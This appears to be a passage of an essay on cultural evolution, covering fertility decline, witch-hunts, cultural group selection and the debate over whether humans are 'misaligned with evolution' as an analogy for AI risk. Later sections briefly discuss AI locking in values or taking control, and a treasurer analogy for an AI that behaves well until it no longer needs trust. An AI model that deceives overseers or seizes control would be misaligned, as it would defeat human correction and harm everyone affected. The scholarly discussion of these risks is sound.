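Over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have come to limit their families to about two children or fewer. Family size still varies widely. Married women among the Hutterites, a strict Christian community, averaged almost 11 children, while some East Asian populations average about one child per woman (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016, *Understanding variation in human fertility*). The decline in family size is puzzling for a theory based on genetic fitness because people began having fewer children just as they became able to feed more.

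Boyd and Richerson explain it through prestigious roles. A young person who wants to become a teacher or a manager has to spend years studying and competing for the position, and having children early makes this harder, so the people who get these positions tend to have postponed children or had few. They are also unusually visible. Pupils and employees who admire them may copy their ambitions and end up with small families too, even if nobody recommended it. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, argues that most people can become parents but a company has only one chief executive, so competition for that job can be fierce enough that people put it ahead of having children.

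In later models that include schooling, parents pass on a liking for education, and educated people learn more from teachers and peers, so a preference for small families can spread faster than it would from parent to child. In one such model, which Colleran reviews, the preference could spread even against strong genetic selection, provided that people learned a lot from their peers and felt little pressure to conform to the old norm. In another model, relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than strangers do, so high fertility may fade once people leave home for school or work and spend less time with their kin. Both accounts are consistent with the large families still found in culturally isolated groups in the United States, such as the Old Order Anabaptists.

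Colleran's main criticism is that most of these models assume high-status people already have fewer children. These models therefore leave out the start of the decline, which most needs explaining.

The main alternative explanation is the cost of children. Where good jobs require schooling, each child costs more to bring up well, and a mother who stays at home gives up more income. Couples who weigh these costs will have fewer children and spend more on each, whatever their neighbours do. Some evolutionary researchers suggest that such couples end up with more descendants in the long run, because their few children do well.

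The evidence is against the idea that small families leave more descendants in the long run. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed a group of Swedes and their descendants. The group was 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, according to Collins in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*. Small families raised the social position of later generations but left fewer descendants. Colleran knew of no evidence from anywhere that small families eventually make up the difference. The economic explanation could still be right, because people can respond to costs without benefiting their genes.

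Copying is hard to distinguish from people weighing the costs and benefits for themselves, because the two often predict the same data. If the richest couples in a town have two children each and others follow, the others may be imitating people they admire, or they may have noticed the advantages of a small family. The effect of education on family size is ambiguous in the same way, since education means people give up more by leaving a career and also exposes pupils to teachers with new ideas.

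There is also some independent geographic evidence for copying. A large study of European provinces between 1870 and 1960 found that once fertility began to fall in one region, neighbouring regions with the same language or culture soon followed, even if they were less developed. One would not expect this from costs alone, although neighbours also share markets and laws. Costs may not fully explain fertility in today's rich countries either. The Institute for Family Studies' *Cohort changes in fertility patterns and the role of shifting priorities* (2026) covers Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and the United States, and argues that fertility also depends on which ways of life people find socially acceptable.

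### Contraception in four Ethiopian villages

A better test is to record who knows whom as a new practice arrives in one place. Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011), in *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, did this with 936 women in four farming and herding villages. The women said when they had first used modern contraception and named up to five women they talked to most and considered best friends. Most of their husbands also named friends, and the researchers recorded where each household lived. For each year from 1995 to 2008, they could check whether a woman was more likely to start using modern contraception if her friends, her husband's friends' wives or her neighbours had already done so.

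The share of women who had ever used contraception rose from under 1 per cent before 1998 to about 19 per cent in 2008. A woman's odds of starting in a given year rose by about 43 per cent with each living child, and were about twice as high if she had been to school. The odds were 78 per cent lower for Orthodox Christians than for Muslims. Friends made little difference. Women named as friends by many others did not start earlier, and they had no special influence on the women who named them. Among those who used contraception, 86 per cent had started before any of their own friends.

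The 86 per cent is weak evidence against copying because it is close to what chance would produce. If 5 per cent of women have used contraception and a woman names two or three friends, she will usually have no user among them, whether or not people copy one another. The researchers' comparison of 32 statistical models is more informative. The best-fitting model left out friends and neighbours, but models that included the distance to the nearest user fitted almost as well, so neighbours may have had a small effect. Friends' use also seemed to matter more to women who already had many children.

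These results are evidence against the idea that contraception spread from friend to friend like an infection, at least at first. They fit the idea that women with several children to feed decided for themselves that they had enough. But about half of the friends the women named were relatives by marriage, who may not be the most likely people to pass on a new idea about family size. Teachers, nurses and priests could have had influence that the friendship data missed. Alvergne and her co-authors suggest that teachers may help explain the effect of schooling, because no woman there continued her studies after marriage, so none used contraception to stay in school.

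The study is also a poor test of Boyd and Richerson's account. The villages had almost no jobs outside farming, so there were few prestigious careers that people might give up having children to pursue. Using contraception also doesn't always mean wanting a small family. Women in the study had 3.7 children on average when they first used it, and Colleran notes that in sub-Saharan Africa users often have more children than non-users.

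Results from Poland give more support to social learning. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, studied 22 communities with high fertility. Families became smaller as average education in the community rose, and this average had a larger effect than a woman's own education. A woman with little schooling who lived among educated people would be expected to have fewer children than her own schooling suggests, as the models of schooling predict. But an educated community may also have better jobs or clinics, and Colleran warns in her review that such group effects may reflect unmeasured causes.

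Costs and social learning both seem to matter, and none of these studies settles how much each contributed. The Ethiopian study comes closest to separating their effects, but only for learning between friends and neighbours.

### Can small families last?

Even if copying made families small, large families might return, because people who want many children have more children to pass that wish on to. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. Each person inherits a preference for a large or a small family from their parents, but can act on it only if at least one of several randomly chosen role models already lives that way. The simulation starts with high birth rates, though 80 per cent of people prefer a small family.

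In this version, role models affect what people do but not what they want. Birth rates fall at first, as more people see an example of the small family they already wanted, but later they rise again and keep rising. Preferences pass only from parent to child, so the rule for vertical transmission applies to them. If a fifth of people want large families and have twice as many children as everyone else, their descendants will be half of the population after two generations and two thirds after three.

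In a second version of the model, new lifestyles keep appearing, children sometimes disagree with their parents, and people can follow a preference without a role model. Birth rates still recover, but not to their original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility may persist if new lifestyles that go with small families keep appearing quickly. Their model leaves out governments, mass media and limited resources, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for forecasting.

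A rebound is less likely if the link between the family sizes of parents and children is weak. Kolk and colleagues cite studies in which this link is substantial and growing. In France, however, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (2019) reports that the link halved between the generation of women born in the late 1920s and the generation born in the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences. Couples in a group that averages five children replace themselves even if half of the children later leave for small-family life, since 2.5 remain. If the group averages 3.5 children and loses the same share, only 1.75 remain, and the group shrinks.

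Collins (2013), in *Fertility is going to go up*, made a similar forecast on genetic grounds. He and Oliver Richards proposed that a recent rise in birth rates in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, as genes for high fertility spread. But Aitken (2024), in *Population decline*, describes a collapse in birth rates that has already left several countries with falling populations, and does not settle whether it is permanent. A decade is too short to refute a prediction about genetic selection, but long enough to show that the rise was poor evidence for this one. The economist Robin Hanson instead blames the decline on cultural drift, which is an argument about competition between groups.

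### Witch-hunts

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. The beliefs behind the killings were well suited to producing more killings. Witches had supposedly made a pact with the Devil and flew at night to gatherings called sabbats. Because witches were thought to work in secret, courts relaxed the usual limits on torture. People confessed under torture, and those who confessed to attending a sabbat could be forced to name other witches they had seen there. Since witches were believed to fly, the people named might live far away.

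The anthropologist Marvin Harris found the witch-hunting system "too well designed" to be an accident, and concluded that the rich had created it to turn the anger of the poor against someone else. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that it looks designed but think nobody designed it. They argue that towns held many different ideas about witches, and that the ideas that happened to cause the largest hunts attracted the most attention and so were copied elsewhere.

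Their main example is the German city of Trier. Around 1590, after years of bad weather, a boy there confessed to attending witches' sabbats and named people he had seen at them. Earlier interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from each suspect, but one suspect in the Trier region named 60. The authorities burned hundreds of people, including the president of the university, Dietrich Flade, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets and sermons spread the story, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a handbook on persecuting witches. Cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg later held trials on a similar scale. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat tended to imagine a modest dance nearby with a few witches, and trials rarely led to more than a few executions.

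The damage to Trier did little to stop the idea from spreading, because reports carried it to other towns whether or not Trier prospered. The costly habit in the model spreads in the same way, but from person to person through peers instead of from town to town through news.

Hofhuis and Boudry reject the older explanations. The persecutors rarely received the property of the dead, and trials were expensive, so most of them were probably not motivated by profit. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made the accusations, which fits badly with a campaign to subdue women. Members of the elite also accused one another. Some anthropologists had proposed that hunting a common enemy relieved tension in a community, but large hunts made tensions worse. For the same reason, Hofhuis and Boudry doubt that hunts spread by making the towns that held them more successful.

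There is also modest evidence that the witch beliefs were not deliberately designed. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches* to encourage persecution, but he barely mentioned the sabbat, the belief that probably did most to spread the trials. A long lull in the hunts followed. Perhaps he didn't know how useful the idea would be, though historians have also suggested that his scholarly format left no room for it.

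The philosopher Mary Midgley used witch-hunts to argue that talk of memes explains nothing, and that we have to understand what people feared and intended. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that the fear was real, as do most of the historians they cite. But selection among beliefs might explain why people in one region feared a huge conspiracy of flying witches while people in another feared a few neighbours, which fear doesn't explain.

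It is harder to say whether it does. The same bad harvests and religious conflicts could have produced large hunts in several towns independently. Interrogators with similar fears might also have exaggerated the same stories in similar ways, which would be the biased transformation Sperber describes. The reports from Trier make some copying very likely, since later persecutors had its example and Binsfeld's book to follow. But showing selection would require knowing what many towns believed before their trials, and whether the beliefs that led to larger trials were then adopted more widely. Hofhuis and Boudry offer well-chosen episodes but not this comparison, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

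Witch-hunts and small families are also different kinds of failure, if small families are a failure at all. In another paper, Boudry and Hofhuis don't call a piece of culture a parasite merely because it reduces people's genetic fitness. A couple with one child may have exactly the life they wanted. But a few decades after the witch trials in Trier, the city's record-keepers were already looking back on them with anguish.

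## Does competition between groups select cultures that help groups succeed?

Witch-hunting spread from Trier even though it badly damaged the town, because other towns copied it. But towns also compete, and one that burns its own officials may lose people, trade or wars to one that doesn't. Cultural group selection happens when cultural variants spread because the groups that hold them grow faster, win more often, last longer or attract more imitators than other groups. If this process is strong, it may explain why people cooperate with thousands of strangers. It would also tend to eliminate practices like the Trier trials and keep culture closer to what helps people survive.

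Darwin proposed a version of this idea in *The Descent of Man*, where he wrote that a tribe with many brave and loyal members, ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good, would defeat most other tribes. He also thought that human groups differed little in their inborn qualities but greatly in their customs.

### Why group selection on genes is usually weak

Suppose a gene makes people more willing to defend their village. Defenders die more often than neighbours who stay at home and get the same protection, so the gene becomes rarer within every village. But villages with many defenders survive more attacks, which tends to make the gene more common overall. The gene spreads only if the second effect is larger.

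Migration usually makes the effect between villages smaller than the effect within them. If 80 per cent of one village and 20 per cent of another carry the gene, and a tenth of each village moves to the other every generation, the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48 after one generation and to about 6 after ten. Once the villages are nearly alike, which of them wins hardly affects how common the gene becomes.

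Migrants can't change their genes, but they can adopt local customs. If all migrants adopt their new village's practice, the gap stays at 60 points however many people move. Cultural group selection can therefore work in groups far too large and too mixed for genetic group selection.

### What keeps neighbouring cultures different

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) lists several reasons why newcomers and their children might take up local customs. People may copy what most people around them do. They often benefit from doing so, since a trader who uses the local weights and measures does more business than one who doesn't. People also prefer to learn from those who resemble them. Preschool children, for example, would rather learn from someone with their own accent.

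Whole systems of rules are especially hard to borrow. An outsider rarely sees all the rules of an irrigation scheme in use, and a single family can't try the scheme alone.

Punishment may be the strongest of these forces. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that if punishing does little harm to the punisher and a lot of harm to the person punished, it can keep almost any norm in place, useful or harmful. A village could fine people for missing the day when everyone clears the ditches, or for working on that day, and either rule could last.

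Researchers ran the same game in 16 societies. Players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. Cooperation was high where players punished people who gave little, but it was low in the societies where players also punished people who gave a lot.

People who obey the norm but leave the punishing to others avoid the burden of punishing, so punishers should gradually disappear. One proposed solution is that people also punish those who fail to punish. Another is that the group pays punishers, for instance by letting them keep the fines, as many communities that share a pasture or fishery do.

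If punishment can sustain many different norms, groups may settle on different ones by chance, and competition between them can then favour the groups with more useful norms. In this version of the theory, cooperating needn't leave an individual worse off, because cheats do worse than everyone else in a group that punishes them.

### Selection at two levels

The Price equation, which splits change into selection and change during transmission, can also be written with groups in the place of individuals:

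change in average *P* = Cov(*Wg*, *Pg*)/*W* + E(*Wg* × *dPg*)/*W*

Here *Pg* is the share of cooperators in a group, and *Wg* is the number of people the group contributes to the next generation per current member, through births or recruits. *W* is the average of *Wg*, and *dPg* is the change in the share of cooperators within the group. The covariance is positive when groups with more cooperators contribute more people per member, and the other term is negative when the share of cooperators falls within groups.

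Suppose two equal-sized groups have 80 per cent and 20 per cent cooperators. Cooperators do worse than others in their own group, so their share falls by 5 percentage points within each group. The first group contributes 1.5 times as much to the next generation as the second, so *Wg* is 1.2 for the first, 0.8 for the second and 1 on average.

The between-group term is the average of *Wg* × *Pg*, 0.56, minus the product of the separate averages, 0.50, which gives +0.06. The within-group term is −0.05, so cooperation rises from 0.50 to 0.51 even though it has fallen in both groups. Counting individuals gives the same result, because 60 per cent of the new generation are in a group with 75 per cent cooperators and 40 per cent are in a group with 15 per cent.

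The gain doesn't last. If the same costs and the same advantage continue, the share of cooperators reaches about 0.515 in the second generation, then falls, and is back near 0.50 by the fourth. By then 84 per cent of people belong to the first group, so selection between groups has little further effect, while cooperators still lose 5 points in every generation. If norms removed this loss, the share of cooperators would rise to 0.56 in one generation and then approach 0.80.

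The outcome depends heavily on how different the groups are. Researchers measure this with *F*, the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups instead of within them. It is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if there is no variation within any group. A costly trait that helps the group can spread only if the benefit to the group is more than (1 − *F*)/*F* times the cost to the individual. In the example *F* is 0.36, so the benefit must be more than about 1.8 times the cost. It is about 2.1 times the cost, so cooperation rises.

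*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared *F* for culture and for genes. It estimated *F* for culture from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and *F* for genes from published data on the same kinds of populations. Between neighbouring countries, *F* averaged about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes. By the formula above, a costly cultural trait would need a group benefit about 11.5 times its cost, and a costly gene would need one about 199 times its cost.

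The comparison shows that cultural group selection has far more variation between groups to act on than genetic group selection does. It doesn't show that any selection took place, because countries also differ in their laws, schools and incomes. People's survey answers may also differ from their behaviour. For example, the Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

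### Three ways for a successful culture to spread

A group's culture can spread because the group conquers or outlasts others. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied raiding among the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya who have no central government. The average cattle raid involves 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. Attacks by other peoples cause about half of all deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana causes 1 per cent. Peers at home punish men who show cowardice on a raid.

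When the researchers described imaginary raids to Turkana men, the men approved of taking animals from another people but strongly disapproved of taking them from another Turkana territory, although their own territory would have gained either way. Competition between whole peoples could produce a norm with this boundary, but so could fear of feuds with neighbours.

Conquest spreads cultural traits slowly. In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) searched the ethnographic record of New Guinea for local groups that had ceased to exist. Roughly 2 to 30 per cent of groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. Members of defeated groups often survived and joined other groups. At these rates, the researchers estimated, a trait that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

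Competition between groups can take centuries to spread a trait. Suppose a trait starts in 1 per cent of groups, and each group with it leaves 1.2 times as many successor groups per generation as each group without it. The trait takes about 37 generations, or 930 years, to reach 90 per cent of groups. With a factor of 1.4, it takes about 500 years. These times are consistent with the slow growth of states over the past 10,000 years, but conquest is too slow to explain customs that change within a lifetime.

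Imitation can be much faster. British firms made the first synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century, but German firms persuaded their provincial governments to support university chemists, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms dominated the world market. After the Second World War, British and American governments, universities and firms copied the German arrangements on a large scale.

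People can also move to successful groups. Many migrants leave countries with unreliable courts and officials for countries with more reliable ones. If they or their children adopt the local norms, those norms gain followers even if nobody in the old country changes their mind.

The rise of Christianity may have combined all of these with a higher birth rate. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* reports the sociologist Rodney Stark's estimate that the number of Christians grew from about 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or about 40 per cent per decade. Stark argued that Christians survived two great plagues at higher rates because they nursed one another. They also forbade the killing of infant girls, which was common in the Roman world, and gained more members through conversion.

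### Evidence from herders and firms

If cooperative norms spread through competition between groups with different cultures, we should also expect people to cooperate most readily with those who share their norms, even those in other groups.

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested this with 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana). They recorded what each person considered right and their willingness to cooperate with members of other clans and peoples. The more similar two groups' norms were, the more willing their members were to cooperate.

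This is better evidence than a survey of cultural differences alone, because the result could have contradicted the hypothesis. But similar norms would make cooperation easier however they arose, since people can predict and trust those who live by the same rules. Groups that already trade or intermarry may also come to share norms as a result.

*The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) examines competition between firms. People who worked in more competitive industries were more trusting. Since trusting people might choose such industries, the paper also examines changes in trust. Trust rose in American states where competition between firms increased, and among individuals who moved to a more competitive industry. In a laboratory experiment, people in groups that faced more competition also became more trusting.

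Four kinds of evidence agree that competition between groups affects trust, and together they make a strong case. They are weaker evidence of selection, because employees whose firm could fail have more reason to work together and may change their behaviour for that reason alone. Selection requires that trusting firms last longer or that others copy them, which has to be measured separately.

In a study of more than 800 American communes over 200 years, those that required demanding rituals of their members tended to survive longer. The rituals may have held members together or kept less committed people from joining.

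### Is cultural group selection the best explanation?

Richerson and colleagues make a broader case. They ask whether people inherit culture, whether they inherit norms in particular, whether groups differ enough, whether cultural differences decide which groups succeed, and whether people have adaptations for cooperation that group selection would best explain. They answer yes to all five questions and write that a no to any of them would lead researchers to other hypotheses.

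One piece of evidence comes from a Tanzanian village, where researchers ran an experiment with two peoples, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe. One player offered part of a sum of money to another, who could refuse it and leave both with nothing. Sukuma players made some of the highest offers ever recorded, while Pimbwe players made low ones. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack, and they are the people expanding into new land.

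Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *The sketch is blank*, object that Richerson and colleagues merely "retrodict" (explain after the fact) that people use language, punish one another and have religion, all of which was already known. They call this "a meager empirical haul after 30 years" and contrast it with evolutionary psychology, which they credit with scores of correct new predictions.

The complaint is partly fair. The fact that human groups have religions is weak evidence for one theory if every rival theory also allows for religion. Richerson and colleagues don't claim that many studies have accurately estimated the strength of any of the three ways in which group selection works, though they point to some pioneering attempts at measurement. But the Kenyan study did test a prediction, and other evidence could count against the theory. For example, finding that neighbouring cultures were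 nearly identical, as neighbouring gene pools are, would seriously undermine it.

Dividing change into within-group and between-group terms also does not by itself show that selection between groups caused the change. In the two-group example, the first group might have contributed more because it had better land. The between-group term would still be +0.06, though cooperation played no part in the group's success. Even when cooperation is the cause, the same change can often be described without mentioning selection on groups, by measuring how well each individual does given who else is in their group. Biologists disagree about how generally the two descriptions are equivalent, but they give the same answer in simple cases.

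People disagree about whether humans are altruists partly because they describe the same behaviour differently. Suppose a person who helps dig a well gets 2 units of benefit for 1 unit of work, while an idle neighbour gets the same 2 units without working. The digger has made a sacrifice compared with the neighbour, but is better off than if they had not dug.

A more serious difficulty is that people can improve their institutions without competing against another group. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey were overfishing their waters. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system for sharing out fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described this and many similar cases. In the Price equation, this is guided variation by a whole village, and it belongs in the transmission term.

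Water users in part of California worked out rules among themselves for sharing groundwater, with no rival group involved. Neighbouring districts later borrowed and adapted the rules, so group selection may have helped spread them even though it played no part in their invention.

Experiments on learning and punishment are evidence against some versions of the theory. In an early version, people copy the majority so faithfully that they make sacrifices for their group. In economic games, however, people mostly copy those who earn the most, and this often reduces cooperation, because the top earners tend to be selfish. In other experiments, people mainly punished those whose better behaviour would benefit the punisher later, rather than anyone who broke a norm.

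Boyd's more recent work fits these results better. He predicts that norms sustained by self-interest will tend to benefit the group, but not that people will be altruists.

If punishment can preserve any norm, one might also expect moralities to be very different. But a survey of 60 cultures found that the cultures approved of much the same things, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. Supporters of cultural group selection can answer that groups with disastrous norms have already disappeared. That may be true, but moralities would also be similar if people everywhere tried to make rules that worked for them.

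Competition between groups with different cultures has clearly shaped history in a broad sense. Farming peoples displaced many foragers, and states absorbed or destroyed societies without them, largely because of differences in technology and organisation. The idea that group selection turned people into self-sacrificing conformists has little support. A more moderate claim is that groups settle on different norms, enforce them, and succeed or fail because of them. This is plausible and fits the evidence from Kenya and from firms, but nobody has shown how much of human cooperation it explains compared with people's deliberate efforts to improve their lives.

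### When a group's success helps its members' genes

Even strong cultural group selection doesn't always favour genetic fitness. When one firm drives another out of business, the winner's methods spread, but the failed firm's employees find other jobs and have about as many children as before. Competition between firms can therefore transform an economy with almost no genetic change.

When the victors in a war kill the losers, their culture and genes spread together, but when they absorb the losers, their culture spreads much further than their genes. The Nuer of southern Sudan expanded at the expense of the Dinka, whom they defeated through better organisation. They killed some Dinka but took many into their own society, where the children of those Dinka grew up as Nuer with Dinka ancestors.

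When a religion grows through births, its culture and its members' genes spread together. One study found that differences in birth rates explained the changing sizes of American Protestant churches in the twentieth century better than conversion did.

Competition between groups favors cultures that increase genetic fitness only in some cases, mainly when groups grow by raising children or lose because their members die. A practice that makes a group rich or admired may spread whether or not the group's members have many children. This partly supports claim (b), that genetic selection no longer steers what humanity does.

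### Has competition between cultures weakened?

Robin Hanson fears that this kind of competition has nearly stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution works well only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the cultures themselves. He thinks there was enough of both three hundred years ago. The world's population doubled about once every thousand years, and hundreds of thousands of largely independent, change-resistant peasant cultures faced war and other harsh tests.

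Since then, the world economy has sped up and now doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks these are merging into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die out, and people admire activists whose reasons for changing them are unrelated to survival. Differences in birth rates still favour some cultures over others, but they take centuries to have much effect.

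In the two-group example, Hanson is worried about the between-group term. Suppose the groups had 55 and 45 per cent cooperators instead of 80 and 20, and the first still contributed 1.5 times as much as the second. The between-group term would fall from +0.06 to +0.01. With the same loss of 5 percentage points inside each group, the share of cooperators would drop from 0.50 to 0.46 in one generation.

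Hanson calls the result cultural drift, and gives falling birth rates as his clearest example. He uses the term for any change that selection doesn't constrain, not only for change by chance, which is its usual meaning. Drift in his sense can therefore have a steady direction.

Critics reply that falling birth rates are compatible with selection. If people came to have small families by copying those they admired, cultural selection spread the habit, which is poorly adapted only for passing on genes.

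The critics are right about the word "selection", but they don't answer Hanson's main point, which is that selection among ideas inside a culture can be strong while selection among cultures is weak. When that happens, ideas that appeal to learners will spread even if they harm the society that holds them, because no rival society replaces it. It is hard to say how far this has happened, since Hanson relies on a broad reading of history and not on measurements of how much selection between cultures has declined.

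Low birth rates may also be less dangerous to a culture than they appear. Medieval cities often had more deaths than births and survived because people kept moving in from the countryside. A rich country can similarly keep its culture if immigrants and their children adopt it. This works only as long as some other places have enough births to keep supplying migrants, and birth rates have been falling in most of the world.

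High-fertility groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews show that selection through births still operates. A group that makes up one person in a thousand, and doubles relative to everyone else every 25 years, would be half the population after about 250 years. To do this, the group would have to maintain its high birth rate and retain its young people for ten generations. Vallinder cites a recent assessment that the growth of some such groups may already be slowing.

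### Keeping cultures different on purpose

Vallinder shares some of Hanson's concern about variety, but he worries mainly about fixing values or institutions permanently. He argues that humans owe their success more to improvements that built up over generations than to individual intelligence, and that people are bad at designing institutions from scratch. A society that made its arrangements permanent would give up the process that produced them. Even arrangements that suited it perfectly might suit it badly later. Almost every past age held values that now seem wrong or horrifying, and there is little reason to think ours is an exception.

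He takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could make such a freeze permanent. In the past, values have changed when states lost wars, rulers died or armies joined rebellions. A world government that relied on AI systems could have no foreign rivals, no ageing leader and no soldiers who might change sides. This assumes that the people who built the systems could get them to pursue the intended aims. If they failed, the AI's values might become permanent instead.

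Vallinder therefore favours experiments with different ways of living. He draws on the philosopher William MacAskill, who recommends free speech, fairly free migration and international rules that prevent any one country from dominating the rest. But Vallinder worries that the world's elites may converge anyway. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, no country allowed the vaccines developed in early 2020 to be tested by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus. Even a democratic world government might leave too little room for competition.

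Variety is useful only if better arrangements have some advantage over worse ones. Trier's neighbours held various beliefs about witches, and those that spread were among the worst. Vallinder accepts that people would need to arrange competition to favour desirable outcomes, which is difficult if they are as bad at designing institutions as he says. A modest form of competition may be enough, in which people can see how others live and are free to leave.

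Free movement and free speech can also reduce variety, because they help people to copy and join whatever is already successful. Early modern Europe may have avoided this problem. Vallinder cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that Europe's many states competed for skilled people, so a thinker persecuted by one ruler could often find work under another. Scholars across the continent wrote to one another in Latin and shared their discoveries, so ideas travelled easily, and no single authority could suppress them everywhere.

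## Did culture escape selection, or only selection on genes?

Hanson's critics say that selection still acts on culture even where competition between whole cultures has weakened. The same point can be turned against the warning about AI. If selection acts on ideas and practices as well as on genes, perhaps humans never escaped it, and their history is no example of a product escaping the process that made it. Set out in premises, the objection is:

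1. The warning about AI says that humans left the process that made them.
2. That process is selection.
3. Selection also acts on human culture.
4. So humans did not leave the process that made them.

### Where the word changes meaning

"Selection" means genetic selection in the second premise, since that is what built human brains, but cultural selection in the third. The conclusion follows only if the two are the same process, and the spread of small families shows that they can work in opposite directions.

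The argument fails even if "selection" keeps one meaning throughout. If it always means genetic selection, the third premise is that practices spread because of what they do for their holders' genes, which is often false. If it means selection of any kind, the third premise and the conclusion are true, but the first premise is not an accurate statement of the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people don't aim at genetic fitness, and that genetic selection was too slow to realign their motives with it. Their warning still applies if culture remains subject to another kind of selection.

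The objection does succeed against anyone who says that culture escaped selection altogether, because that person treats genetic selection as the only kind.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue published in October 2023, names the two meanings. One participant, TekhneMakre, calls the first "General Evolution", in which any pattern that gets more of itself made becomes common, whether it is a gene, an organism or a catchy idea. The second, "Lineage Evolution", is the line of descent from the first living thing to one present species, with selection among gene variants at every step. TekhneMakre thinks the warning concerns the second, because nearly all of the design in humans came from it. In every generation, selection sorted thousands of our ancestors by how many descendants they left, while one species replaced another only occasionally.

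An objector therefore has to argue either that humans have done well by the measure of genetic selection, or that the general process of selection is the right comparison for AI. Jacob Cannell, the other participant in the dialogue, argues both.

### Counting people instead of motives

Cannell accepts that many individuals do little to spread their genes, but in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) he argues that this is the wrong thing to look at. He judges the result by the whole species, using something like the number of copies of human genes in the world. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. (There are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.)

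On this measure, a failure would be a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing and die out. Cannell writes that if this happened often, we would find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and we don't. But as one of his critics replies, we would also find no ruins if intelligence like ours hardly ever evolved, so their absence is only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

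Cannell compares Soares to an engineer who criticises one part of a machine and ignores how well the machine performs. Genetic selection works by sorting the animals that reproduce from the many that don't, so a species can flourish while most of its members do badly. In the dialogue he argues more precisely that human brains have reshaped the world according to human desires, which only roughly track genetic fitness. Yet the resulting world contains an enormous number of human genes, so the mismatch between desires and fitness can't have done much damage so far.

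TekhneMakre has two main replies. The first is that we should compare people's reproduction with what they could achieve if they were trying. Few men show much interest in donating sperm, and many couples who could raise more children deliberately avoid having them. The second is that population growth may have been a by-product. People developed technology for their own reasons, and for a while it also helped more children survive. Similarly, a club treasurer who plans to steal the funds may first work hard to increase them, so the members would learn little from years of growth about what she will do once she no longer needs their trust.

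The history of birth rates fits the second reply quite well, since people began having fewer children just as they became able to raise more.

Cannell answers that predictions about what humans will do to their genes aren't evidence yet, and that it is circular to support one forecast of disaster with another. He is right that a forecast can't support itself. But he also accepts that we could learn something from observing an AI's mental states before it acted on them. People's present wishes are evidence of the same kind, and some transhumanists say they would give up their biological bodies as soon as they could.

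The two sides also disagree about what counts as failure. One commenter guesses that even a good future would contain about 1 per cent of the gene copies it could have contained, and calls that a failure of evolution. Cannell replies that nobody would say a person with $100 billion had failed to get rich just because $100 trillion might have been possible. He adds that the usual warning about AI is that it will kill everyone, not that it will leave people with less than 1 per cent of what they might have had.

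Cannell's best point is that the human case doesn't show that a mismatch in motives quickly destroys whatever the original process favoured. But his optimism depends on there being many humans with varied aims. He estimates that if a single medieval person took over the world by powerful magic, the resulting world would have a 50 to 90 per cent chance of still doing reasonably well by genetic fitness. For the same reason, he thinks disaster is more likely if one AI system suddenly gains control.

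### A gene can spread while its species shrinks

Cannell says that his argument works with any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. TekhneMakre disagrees, because genetic selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to their total number. In TekhneMakre's example, carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy of the gene makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less and everyone else reproduce more. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if this drives the species to extinction.

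Suppose that offspring inherit gene A from a single parent, and that carriers always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. Suppose also that the harm grows as the gene spreads, until everyone leaves 30 per cent fewer offspring than they otherwise would. If 1 per cent of the population starts with the gene, about half has it after 48 generations and 99 per cent after 96. The average animal then leaves 0.77 (1.1 × 0.7) of the offspring needed to replace it. If nothing makes up the loss, the population falls by more than 90 per cent over the next ten generations, yet no individual would gain by giving up the gene.

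Real species come close to this. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, takes an example from an evolution textbook. Some bushes in a population grow trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. These trees gain water and nutrients and become common. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and spend energy on wood instead of fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

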